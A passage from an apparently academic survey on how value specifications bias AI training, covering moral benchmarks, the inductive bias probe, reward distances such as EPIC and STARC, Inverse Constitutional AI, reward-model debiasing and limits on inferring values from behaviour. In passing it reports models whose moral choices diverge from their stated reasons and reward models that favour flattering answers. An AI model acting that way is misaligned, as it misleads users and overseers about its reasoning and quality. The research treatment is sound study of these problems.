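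Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics and compared them with the human ones on 100 cases. Humans and models each included roughly 900 criteria about consequences that the other had missed. But models added 2,559 criteria about practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way, while humans added 542. A developer who replaced human rubrics with model-written ones would therefore select more for balance and careful framing.

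Good moral language may not show that a model will act well. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the explanations of 13 models on a scale of moral development. Nearly all the explanations fell in the two highest stages, regardless of model size or prompt, and some models' choices did not match their stated reasons. Standard ethical vignettes may also substantially overestimate what models can do, according to *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). Models generally did better than non-expert humans on these vignettes, but the writer of a vignette has already picked out the morally relevant facts, while real situations are full of irrelevant detail.

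### Construct validity and datasets for each theory

These are all problems of *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what its designers intend. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly, so they ask whether a test covers every important aspect of the trait, predicts later behaviour, and agrees with other tests of the same trait but not with tests of different traits.

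*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, August 2026) applies this idea to moral evaluations and distinguishes two tasks. The *moral value problem* is to predict how a population will judge a question. The *moral norm problem* is to reach a judgment by validly applying the principles of a given theory to the relevant features of a case. A model could match public opinion without being able to apply any theory, or apply a theory correctly and reach an unpopular verdict.

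Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers often measure what a model cares about but make claims about how it reasons morally. Their main example is moral foundations theory, which psychologists use to describe what people care about, such as harm and fairness. Someone who cares a great deal about harm might add up harms across everyone affected, as a utilitarian would, or refuse to use one person to save others, as a Kantian would. A high score for caring about harm is consistent with either approach. Kierans and colleagues criticise one benchmark that defines moral reasoning as applying principles but scores models by their pattern of moral foundations.

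A review of nine benchmarks found that none met all the reviewers' requirements. The field has no shared data on what each theory implies. Tests that examine reasoning seldom establish whether a model applied a principle or only mentioned it. Tests also rarely require models to work out which features of a situation matter, so a model gets no credit for noticing something the designers overlooked.

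As a remedy, Kierans and colleagues call for experts to build shared datasets that set out the principles of consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism, and how each applies to particular cases. They also want researchers to report how closely a model agrees with people separately from how well it can apply norms, and how well it reasons separately from the verdict it reaches.

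Such datasets would answer much of LaCroix and Luccioni's objection, because a question about what a theory implies in a given case can have a right answer even if no theory is true. They would also make the theoretical stance visible, so a developer could see that a model handles duties badly, not just that it scores low on ethics. And since a good student can explain a theory without believing it, selecting for this skill needn't push a model towards any one theory.

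The datasets' creators would still have to decide which theories to include, and the proposed list leaves out Confucian ethics, for instance. They would also have to decide which version of each theory is standard. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) gives the example of rule utilitarianism, which judges actions by rules but judges the rules by their consequences. The same explanation might count as consequentialist in one dataset and deontological in another.

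Averaging the results would introduce another bias. If five theories have equal weight, consequentialism determines a fifth of the total. If the designers add a separate dataset for rule utilitarianism, which is a form of consequentialism, consequentialism's share rises to a third, even though there is no new reason to believe it. The Borda count has a similar weakness, since adding an alternative can change the ranking of the others.

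*MoReBench* already includes a small version of what Kierans and colleagues propose, with 30 cases for each of five theories. When told which theory to use, models averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology and 64.8% on act utilitarianism, but 58.0% on virtue ethics and 56.7% on contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would accept. *MoReBench* interprets this as partiality towards the first two. But each theory has its own cases and criteria, so the virtue ethics criteria may be harder to meet. A model can also apply a theory well without favouring it, and two small models in other studies leaned towards virtue ethics when not told which theory to use.

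Shared datasets could therefore reduce the bias or entrench it, depending mostly on how developers use them. They would probably reduce it if researchers reported results for each theory separately and kept some cases out of training. If companies averaged the scores and trained models on the published cases, one group's interpretation of Kant could become the version that every assistant learns. A model may do well under one version of consequentialism and badly under another. Kierans and colleagues see rival datasets as an obstacle because there is no clear basis for comparing such results, but the discrepancy shows how much a score depends on the version. Researchers would no longer see this if everyone adopted a single standard. It would be safer to commission several versions of each theory from experts who disagree, and to prefer models that do well on versions they were not trained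 on.

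## Methods for measuring the bias

Projectability tests and moral benchmarks record the verdicts a model gives. Two models can give the same verdicts while relying on different features, and the difference may appear only in unusual cases. Other methods give more direct evidence of which features a model relies on. The most direct method examines how a model learns from new examples.

### The inductive bias probe

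In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) infer a model's inductive bias from how it extrapolates from a few examples. Their *inductive bias probe* needs a *state map* $\phi$, which assigns each input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$. The map is a hypothesis about which distinctions between inputs matter. In the board game Othello, for example, an input is a list of moves and its state is the resulting board.

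The researcher creates many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, for instance by tossing a coin for each state. A fresh copy of the model learns from each dataset $D$, which yields a prediction function $\hat m_D$. The researcher then compares the predictions for pairs of inputs outside the dataset. With yes/no labels, two probabilities summarise the result:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X) = \hat m_D(X') \,\big|\, \phi(X) = \phi(X')\big],$$

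$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X) \neq \hat m_D(X') \,\big|\, \phi(X) \neq \phi(X')\big].$$

R-IB measures how well the model *respects* states, by treating inputs in the same state alike. D-IB measures how well it *distinguishes* between different states. Neither is enough alone. For example, a model that gives every input the same answer has a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0.

The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because several extrapolations may be consistent with the same state map. Vafa and colleagues compare the model with an *oracle*, a learner that receives the true states and fits the best permitted function of them. When outputs are numbers, they measure how well the prediction for one input predicts that for another across all the datasets:

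$$\hat I(x, x') = -\min_{h} \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x)),\, \hat m_D(x')\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of error and $h$ is a rule for turning one prediction into the other. They plot this against the oracle's value for the same pairs. A model that extrapolates exactly as the oracle does falls on the diagonal.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planets' positions. Its predictions were nearly perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. When they trained it to predict gravitational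 force and searched for a formula that matched its output, they got a different and nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search on an oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law.

Missing information probably doesn't fully explain the model's poor results. A light planet's mass hardly affects its path around a heavy sun, so the orbits may not have contained enough information for any learner to work out the mass from positions. But Vafa and colleagues also ran a version with two bodies of similar mass, in which they gave the model two labelled points from each orbit before it predicted the rest, and it still did badly.

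The next test was a *lattice*, in which an agent moves left or right along a line and the state is its position. Models did well with two positions and worse as the number rose to five. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The Othello results are the most relevant to value specifications. After training on 20 million games, every model's preferred move was legal about 90% of the time or more. But the transformer's R-IB was 0.70, almost the same as an untrained copy's (0.71), and its D-IB was lower (0.62 against 0.84). Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping boards by their legal moves, since training had rewarded only next-move prediction. They split D-IB by whether the boards being compared had the same legal moves, and found that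 every model was more likely to confuse different boards when they did. The objective seems to have influenced which distinctions the models generalised by. A reward that depends only on benefit might similarly affect how a model treats promises, though a network trained from scratch on a game is very different from a pretrained assistant.

Conventional probes try to read a state from a network's internal activity. They can't show whether a distinction affects what a model learns, because the model may contain the distinction without using it to learn anything new.

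### Applying the probe to benefit and promises

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to physics and games rather than values, and the experiments on moral training described earlier measured refusals, opinions and choices without it. The calculation below is therefore an illustration, not an experimental result.

The four kinds of action in the benefit-and-promise example can serve as states. Tossing a coin for each state picks one of the 16 possible rules at random. Suppose every dataset includes all four states and the test cases are spread evenly over them.

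The oracle learns the four labels. It treats cases in the same state alike, so its R-IB is 1. The labels of two different states are independent coin tosses and differ half the time, so its D-IB is 1/2.

A learner that sees only benefit also has an R-IB of 1, because cases in the same state are equally beneficial. When the two beneficial states have conflicting labels, it can't fit both, so let it toss a coin. Its verdicts on beneficial and non-beneficial actions are then two independent fair coins. Now compare any state with the other three. One of them differs only in whether the action breaks a promise, and the learner never distinguishes it. The other two differ in benefit, and the learner's verdicts on them differ half the time. So

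$$\text{D-IB} = \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A learner that sees only promises gets the same two scores. To tell the learners apart, one has to split D-IB by the feature on which they differ, as Vafa and colleagues did with legal moves.

| Learner | R-IB | D-IB | D-IB, only promise differs | D-IB, only benefit differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
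| Sees only benefit | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sees only promises | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always gives the same answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses afresh for each case | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The benefit-only learner has a hard bias. A learner with a soft bias scores between the benefit-only learner and the oracle. For example, a learner that ignores promises in a share $s$ of the datasets, and otherwise matches the oracle, has a D-IB of $1/2 - s/6$. These scores are raw probabilities, so they aren't comparable with the rescaled scores for the lattice and Othello.

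To try this on a language model, researchers could write many short scenarios for each state, with different people and settings, and label them with meaningless words such as "blue" and "green". Labels such as "permissible" would bring in the model's existing moral views, which might make some random rules easier to learn than others. The probe also works when the examples go into the prompt, so researchers wouldn't have to train a hundred copies of the model. Comparing scores before and after training on a specification would show how that training changed the model's bias. For example, if the promise column fell from 1/2 towards 0 after training on a benefit-only reward, the model would have become less inclined to generalise by promises.

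Because the labels are random, the probe measures which distinctions a model uses but not which verdicts it favours. A model that treats every broken promise as wrong and one that treats every broken promise as fine can have identical scores. Detecting that difference requires giving the model datasets that leave the moral question open, like the two original verdicts, and counting how often it adopts each of the four rules that fit them.

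### Distances between reward functions

Two specifications that are both reward functions can be compared without training anything, but subtracting one from the other doesn't measure how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by a large positive constant can make the difference arbitrarily large without changing the ranking. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

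Training a policy on each reward and watching how the policy behaves is also unreliable. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, as the user would like, but when A becomes unavailable it goes to C, the user's last choice.

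"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" proposes a distance called *EPIC* (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which is zero when two rewards differ only by positive scaling and *potential shaping*. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Over a whole course of events, the discounted additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state. Suppose shaping gives an agent 4.5 points for making a promise and takes away 5 on the next step, when the promise ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$. The shaping doesn't change which policies are best, though someone who saw only the 4.5 points would think that the reward encouraged promises.

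EPIC removes shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn from distributions the researcher chooses. The distance is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a *coverage distribution* of possible transitions. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exact opposites.

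In a single choice with no later consequences, standardising only subtracts a constant, so the correlation alone determines the distance. For example, one reward might give 1 for benefit and another 1 for breaking no promise. If all four combinations of benefit and promise-keeping are equally common, the rewards are uncorrelated and the distance is about 0.71. If the coverage distribution includes only the two combinations in the original examples, the rewards are perfectly correlated and the distance is 0. If those two make up 90% of cases, equally divided, and the other two split the rest evenly, the distance is about 0.32. The choice of cases therefore matters as much here as in any moral benchmark.

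Gleave and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite environments. If an agent follows the best policy for reward $R_B$ when the true reward is $R_A$, its loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B),$$

where $K$ grows when the coverage distribution neglects transitions that the policies make. The bound is loose. If rewards are always +1 or −1, no policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$, so even with $K = 1$ the guarantee tells us nothing new unless the distance is below one eighth. There is no general guarantee in the other direction. In a world where actions have no effect, every policy does equally well, and even opposite rewards cause no loss.

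EPIC also compares rewards on transitions that may be impossible in practice. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects to this because a learned reward can be inaccurate on inputs unlike its training data, and it proposes an alternative distance.

 A reward model that has seen only ordinary conversations may give arbitrary scores to ones that could never happen.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that account for how the environment works. STARC also treats moving reward between the possible results of an action as harmless if the average stays the same. If a reminder reaches a friend half the time, giving 2 points when it arrives is equivalent to giving 1 point for sending it. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by this redistribution, shaping and positive scaling, so a STARC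 distance of zero means the rankings are identical.

Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss. They also argue that EPIC provides neither bound when the comparison covers every pair of policies, not only the best ones. STARC's stronger guarantee holds only for a particular environment, so designers need to know what each action does there. They know this for a grid world, but they can't specify how people will respond to every answer an assistant gives.

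Both distances compare specifications without accounting for the learner, so two rewards at distance zero can still have different effects on training. In the earlier example of a model that starts out keeping a promise 10% of the time, doubling the extra reward for keeping it can raise the final rate from 25% to 50%, yet EPIC and STARC treat the two rewards as identical. Two rewards can also be far apart yet have the same effect on training if they differ only on outputs the model never produces. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an introduction to this line of work by one of STARC's developers, acknowledges that the research doesn't help with *inner alignment*, the question of whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers specified.

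### Recovering principles from preferences

Many specifications consist of comparisons that nobody has summarised in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) works backwards from them. Given the original preferences $p_o$, it looks for a constitution $c$ of at most $n$ principles that lets a language model $M$ reproduce those preferences as often as possible:

$$\max_{c\,:\,|c| \le n} \ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big).$$

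A language model proposes principles that might explain the comparisons. The algorithm then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well the remaining principles predict the preferences, and returns the most predictive ones. These principles can reveal a tendency in the data that its collectors didn't intend.

Several constitutions may fit the same comparisons equally well because each comparison records only which answer won. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example from a public dataset in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply says that it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other names the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the second reply and wrote that the first seemed snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw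 only the choice might naturally guess that the annotator preferred the second reply because it was more detailed.

More comparisons help only where the candidate principles disagree. Suppose annotators always choose the answer with the more open tone, and that answer is also the more detailed one in 95% of pairs. A constitution whose only principle is to prefer detail would then agree with the annotators 95% of the time, which most people would accept as a success. It would choose wrongly in the remaining 5%, where the two principles lead to different choices.

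Bell and colleagues extract principles from the annotators' written reasons. They score each principle by dividing its number of correct predictions by nine plus the number of comparisons to which it is relevant. The added nine lowers the scores of principles that rarely apply. For example, a principle about promises that applies to six comparisons and gets all six right would score 6/15 = 0.40, while a principle about brevity that gets 360 of 600 right would score about 0.59. A method for discovering values can therefore introduce its own bias, in this case against values that seldom come up.

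They partly correct for this by taking half of their ten principles from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. Fairness appeared in 11.5% of those statements but only 0.7% of the annotators' reasons. Bell and colleagues suggest that people comparing a well-behaved model's answers rarely have reason to mention values those answers already reflect.

Of 51 people who compared the resulting constitution with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, 41 preferred it for their own use. The new constitution drew on both the written reasons and the survey, so the preference may not be due to the reasons. All 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and these themes are much more common in the survey than in the reasons. Separating the effects of the two sources would require a constitution based on the reasons alone.

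The team also trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each constitution. The two copies had nearly the same general knowledge, but on 100 provocative prompts the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions 11% of the time, compared with 37% for the other. This is evidence that a constitution affects behaviour, but it is a rough test of the specification's bias because each model trained on its own set of revised answers.

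Bell and colleagues consider underdetermination an inherent limit of inferring principles from annotations. Annotators' stated reasons narrow the range of explanations for their choices, but people can give several reasons for one choice, and a language model still has to turn an informal remark into a general rule.

### Removing a known bias from a reward model

Researchers can test the influence of a known unwanted trait by removing it and seeing what changes. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) do this during training in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They use "inductive bias" to mean a trait, such as length, that correlates with human preferences without making answers better. This is closer to skewed data than to Mitchell's sense of the term, but a reward model that learns the trait will use it to score new answers.

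Their method depends on *mutual information*, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $\bar y$, let $\hat p$ be the reward model's choice between the answers and $b$ the unwanted trait. Training aims to maximise

$$I(\hat p;\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(\hat p;\, b).$$

The reward model's training objective has two terms. The first rewards the model for using the content of the answers, and in practice becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second penalises choices that reveal the trait, such as which answer is longer. This second term can't be calculated exactly, so a small second network learns to predict the trait from the reward model's internal activity, and the reward model learns to make that prediction harder.

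The results vary by trait. The correlation between score and length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. For formatting, Li and colleagues planted false labels in the training data so that an ordinary reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%. Their method brought both rates to about 50%. Accuracy rose in three of the four parts of a general benchmark but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth.

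They also added flattery to training answers, using the phrase "Yes, you are right." In the most contaminated dataset, the phrase usually accompanied the preferred answer. When it accompanied the worse answer in testing, the ordinary reward model chose the better answer 79.7% of the time, and the corrected model did so 86.2% of the time.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit a finished reward model instead of training a new one. In such a model, the score is usually a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the network's final internal features $h$. BiasReducer learns a direction $C$ among those features that varies with a trait, then replaces the weights with

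$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C.$$

If a model gave correctness a weight of 3 and length a weight of 2, and $C$ pointed exactly along length, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 would cut the weight on length to 1. Real directions mix several features, so BiasReducer uses the strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy too much on held-out comparisons.

For each new dataset, the method ranks the traits twice, once by how strongly scores vary with each trait and once by how much the corresponding edit would change the scores. It adds the two ranks, much like a Borda count, and applies the edits for the traits with the highest combined ranks. It doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

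The table shows average accuracy for five reward models, where choosing at random would score 50%.

| Test | Original | Retraining method | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, 18 points, only raised the models to chance on a test where style conflicts with people's preferences. The edits also affected training. A small Qwen model's average answer grew from 274 words to 331 when it was trained with the original reward, but only to 285 with the edited reward, which also led to a slightly higher quality rating.

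Both methods target traits such as length, formatting and sycophancy, rather than theories of value. An editor can make an answer longer without changing what it recommends, so the two versions provide a clean contrast, but replacing a consequentialist answer with a deontological one may change the recommendation itself. A reward model that had lost all sensitivity to benefit would also be bad at assessing whether an answer helps anyone.

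Neither formula distinguishes a bias from a value, so the list of traits to remove is another value specification. If someone entered promise-keeping as the unwanted trait, the methods would target it for removal in the same way. BiasReducer's list includes hedging, which can be padding in an answer about arithmetic but a fair description of the evidence in an answer about abortion.

### Someone has to name the alternative

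The inductive bias probe can test a proposed state map but can't produce one. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods that construct the map from a model's behaviour. EPIC and STARC require both rewards to be defined over the same states and actions, so the distance can show that a reward ignores promises only if someone has included promises in the description of those states and actions. The information penalty needs a label for each unwanted trait, and BiasReducer can choose only from its list.

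Inverse Constitutional AI comes closest to an exception, because a language model rather than the researchers proposes the principles. The method can then find only the principles that model proposes, which depend partly on its training. Exhaustive token search doesn't require researchers to choose the possible answers in advance, but they still choose the question and a dictionary for interpreting the results.

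A negative result applies only to the alternatives that researchers named. For example, finding that a benefit-based constitution leaves a model's treatment of promises unchanged doesn't show whether it changed the model's treatment of consent. Even when researchers name a trait, their test cases may not measure it, which is the problem of construct validity.

### A controlled design

No single method separates a specification's effect from everything else in training, but an experiment that combined these methods could come close. As in the original example, the training cases would be beneficial actions that break no promise and harmful actions that break a promise. Every model would receive the same cases with the same verdicts, and only one sentence of explanation would differ between models.

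- The *benefit* models read that the verdict follows from the good or harm done.
- The *promise* models read that it follows from the promise kept or broken.
- The *control* models read a sentence of similar length that mentions neither.

The researchers would then test all the models on the two kinds of action missing from training. Since the training verdicts were identical, a consistent difference between the benefit and promise models must come from the explanations. The control models would show which way the starting model already leaned. All three groups should agree on new examples of the two kinds used in training. If they didn't, one group might have learned the task less well.

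Each condition needs several training runs, because chance differences between runs can look like effects. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two conditions with one run each has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 10 points is weak evidence. With five runs per condition, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and the same gap would be hard to dismiss. Repeating the experiment on a second base model would show whether the specification's effect depends on the model. Three conditions with five runs each on two base models make 30 runs, which is feasible with small models and about a thousand examples per run.

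Running the inductive bias probe with meaningless labels before and after training could show whether the explanations changed the distinctions the models draw or only their verdicts. The benefit models' results would then be fairly easy to interpret.

| Verdicts, compared with the control models | D-IB when only the promise differs | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Unchanged | The models still use promises to generalise but give them less weight in moral verdicts |
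| Different | Lower | The models have become less inclined to generalise by promises at all |
| Same | Lower | The specification had an effect that the verdicts missed |
| Same | Unchanged | No effect on these two features that the experiment could detect |

The tests should include choices in which the model gives no reasons, since a model may otherwise repeat a sentence from its training without acting on it. Some should involve actions, such as deciding whether to cancel a booking that the user has promised to a colleague.

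This version tests only the effect of a specification's text. To test the effect of a restricted vocabulary, the researchers could fit two reward models to the same human comparisons, one restricted to benefit and the other to promises, and train an assistant with each. The rewards would differ on some of the assistants' answers, so the experiment would measure the specification's total effect, not generalisation alone.

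The design still requires the researchers to name the two values, benefit and promises, in advance. To partly address this, they could collect answers from the benefit and promise models to a wide range of unrelated prompts, mark the benefit model's answer as "preferred" in every pair, and run Inverse Constitutional AI on the pairs. The recovered principles would describe how the two models differ, perhaps in ways nobody had planned to test. The researchers could then write new cases about those differences and repeat the comparison on fresh training runs.

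## Whether built-in assumptions can be avoided, and how strong they should be

A designer who distrusts every moral theory might instead have a system learn values through *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which it observes people's behaviour and infers the reward behind it. Even this approach has to assume something about how people's values lead to their actions. People forget, misjudge and give in to temptation, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to their values.

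### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a system could learn if it assumed nothing about this step. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, the decision procedure that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To set aside the difficulty of collecting data, they suppose that the system knows the whole policy, so it can predict every choice the person would make.

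Even then, every reward function is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because some planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given.

Suppose Priya phones her mother on Sundays if her phone reminds her, and otherwise doesn't. An assistant knows this pattern perfectly and can now start the call itself or block it. Each row below is a complete explanation of her behaviour.

| How Priya decides | What she values | Best after a reminder | Best without one |
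|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses well when reminded, otherwise forgets | Calling | call | call |
| Always does what she values most | Calling if reminded, not calling if not | call | no call |
| Follows a habit, whatever she values | Neither | either | either |
| Always does what she values least | Not calling if reminded, calling if not | no call | call |
| Chooses badly when reminded, otherwise forgets | Not calling | no call | no call |

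Together, the rows include a recommendation for every possible combination of outcomes. Watching Priya for more Sundays won't help, since the assistant already knows what she will do. Observing someone in many environments reduces some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't necessarily reduce this one.

The assistant has no safe choice either. Whatever outcome it picks for each kind of Sunday, that choice is the worst possible one in some row. If it tosses a coin each time, it still loses half of what is at stake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for any policy, there is a reward function under which the policy's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

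### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would pick the first row without hesitation, and one might hope that preferring simple explanations would lead to the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument has two parts.

Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for any compatible pair needs only a few more instructions to become a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy. A few extra instructions also turn the policy into a degenerate pair like the one in the second row, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that chooses the highest reward. Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits and each conversion adds at most 100. Every compatible pair then takes at least 9,900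 bits, and the degenerate pair takes at most 10,100, so it is within 200 bits of the shortest possible.

They then argue, without proving it, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much longer. It has to include details such as the size of each human bias, as well as its existence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If the reasonable pair were only 500 bits longer than a degenerate one, the usual simplicity prior, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, would favour the degenerate pair by a factor of $2^{500}$. Priya's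 case is too small to illustrate this, since "forgets unless reminded" is about as short as its rivals.

The last row of the table shows a separate problem. If we reverse the reward and also make the planner treat its reward as though it had the opposite sign, the behaviour stays the same. This takes so few instructions that Armstrong and Mindermann call the original and reversed planner-reward pairs comparable in complexity. That slightly overstates their similarity, because a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Simplicity might therefore favour one sign quite strongly, but the proof gives no reason to think it would favour the right one.

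All of this depends on the programming language, because a language designed for the purpose could express the correct pair as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, and anyone who chose one would be building the answer into it.

They conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Two would be enough to settle Priya's case. If reminders affect what she remembers but not what she values, the second and fourth rows are ruled out. If her choices show what she values when the matter is on her mind, the third and fifth are ruled out too. But the second assumption could be false. Perhaps the reminders come from a sister who sulks when Priya doesn't call, and Priya calls even though she would rather not.

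The assistant could ask her. Her answer is also behaviour, so using it means assuming she is sincere and knows what she wants. Those assumptions are usually sensible, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few like them, with enough data, will be sufficient. They point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree, which would be impossible without shared assumptions that weren't learned from observation alone.

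A pretrained language model may pick up many of these assumptions, because human writing is full of people explaining one another's lapses. Developers therefore may not have to write every assumption by hand, but they still have to assume that those explanations deserve trust, which is consistent with the theorem.

### How wrong an assumption about people can be

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) fix an assumption about how people choose, then work out how much people's behaviour reveals about their reward and how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong too.

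They study three common assumptions. The first is that people always act optimally. The second, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that people usually choose well but make mistakes, and make costly ones less often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The third, *maximal causal entropy*, is that people trade reward against keeping their choices random.

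| Assumption | What behaviour reveals if it is true | Errors that leave the ranking of policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | the best policies, but rarely how the others rank | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | the full ranking of policies | a wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | the full ranking of policies | a wrong weight on randomness |

Fallible people reveal more about their preferences than perfect ones because their mistakes contain information. Suppose someone chooses A over B nine times in ten, and A over C 99 times in 100. Under Boltzmann rationality, A is better than B by $2.2/\beta$ and better than C by $4.6/\beta$, so B is better than C. An optimal chooser would pick A every time and reveal nothing about how B compares with C. Misjudging $\beta$ stretches or shrinks both gaps without changing the order. If we only want to know which policies are best, the Boltzmann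 assumption can be wrong in more ways than this and still give the right answer, as long as the person takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often.

None of the three assumptions is robust to even a small error about how the world works. In the earlier example of a reminder that reaches a friend half the time, valuing its arrival at 1,000 and its loss at −998 is equivalent to valuing sending it at 1. If 51% of reminders arrive, the reward based on arrival and loss averages about 21. If arrival is instead valued at −998 and loss at 1,000, it averages about −19. A system that learned a reward when half of reminders arrived could therefore be badly wrong when 51% do.

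Skalse and Abate prove that a change in the environment, however small, can put the inferred reward as far from the true one as a STARC metric allows. The same holds for a change in the discount factor in any environment where actions have different effects. This second result is a problem because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

These are worst cases, and hardly anyone values reminders so extravagantly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of the failures. If we assume that rewards depend on what a person does and not on how it turns out, the reminder example no longer arises. This assumption helps only if it is true of the person, and many people care how things turn out.

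### What the theorem on inductive bias shows

Skalse and Abate also ask whether a learner's own inductive bias could resolve the ambiguity. Let $f$ be the assumed link from rewards to behaviour. They define an inductive bias as a rule $I$ that picks, for any possible data $x$, one reward that would have produced $x$, so that $f(I(x)) = x$. They prove that such a rule guarantees a learned reward good enough for a given purpose if and only if every reward that fits the data is already good enough.

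To prove this, suppose two true rewards would produce the same data but require different answers. The rule receives the same data in both cases, so it makes the same choice, which must be wrong in at least one of them. If no two rewards conflict in this way, any choice that fits the data will work.

Inductive bias can still affect how often a system learns the right values, because the theorem only rules out a bias that works for every possible true reward, much as the no-free-lunch theorem does for prediction. In the original example, the benefit rule and the promise rule both fit the two verdicts. Suppose 90% of people follow the promise rule and 10% follow the benefit rule. A learner biased towards promises will be right about nine people in ten, and one biased towards benefit will be right about one in ten. Both fail by the theorem's standard, because neither is right about everyone.

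Even the worst case can improve when we measure how far the learned reward is from the true one, instead of asking whether they are equivalent. If the two most distant rewards that fit the data are 0.4 apart, any reward we choose is at least 0.2 from one of them, but one in the middle might be within 0.2 of every reward that fits. Skalse and Abate do not expect this to change their main results much, since the range of compatible rewards in the cases they study is usually either zero or very large.

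They also sketch a probabilistic version. A learner that prefers simple rewards can, with high probability, get close to the true reward if true rewards are probably simple and the learner's assumption about behaviour is good enough for simple rewards. The learner's bias then helps, but only because it matches an assumption about people.

### From needing assumptions to needing a moral theory

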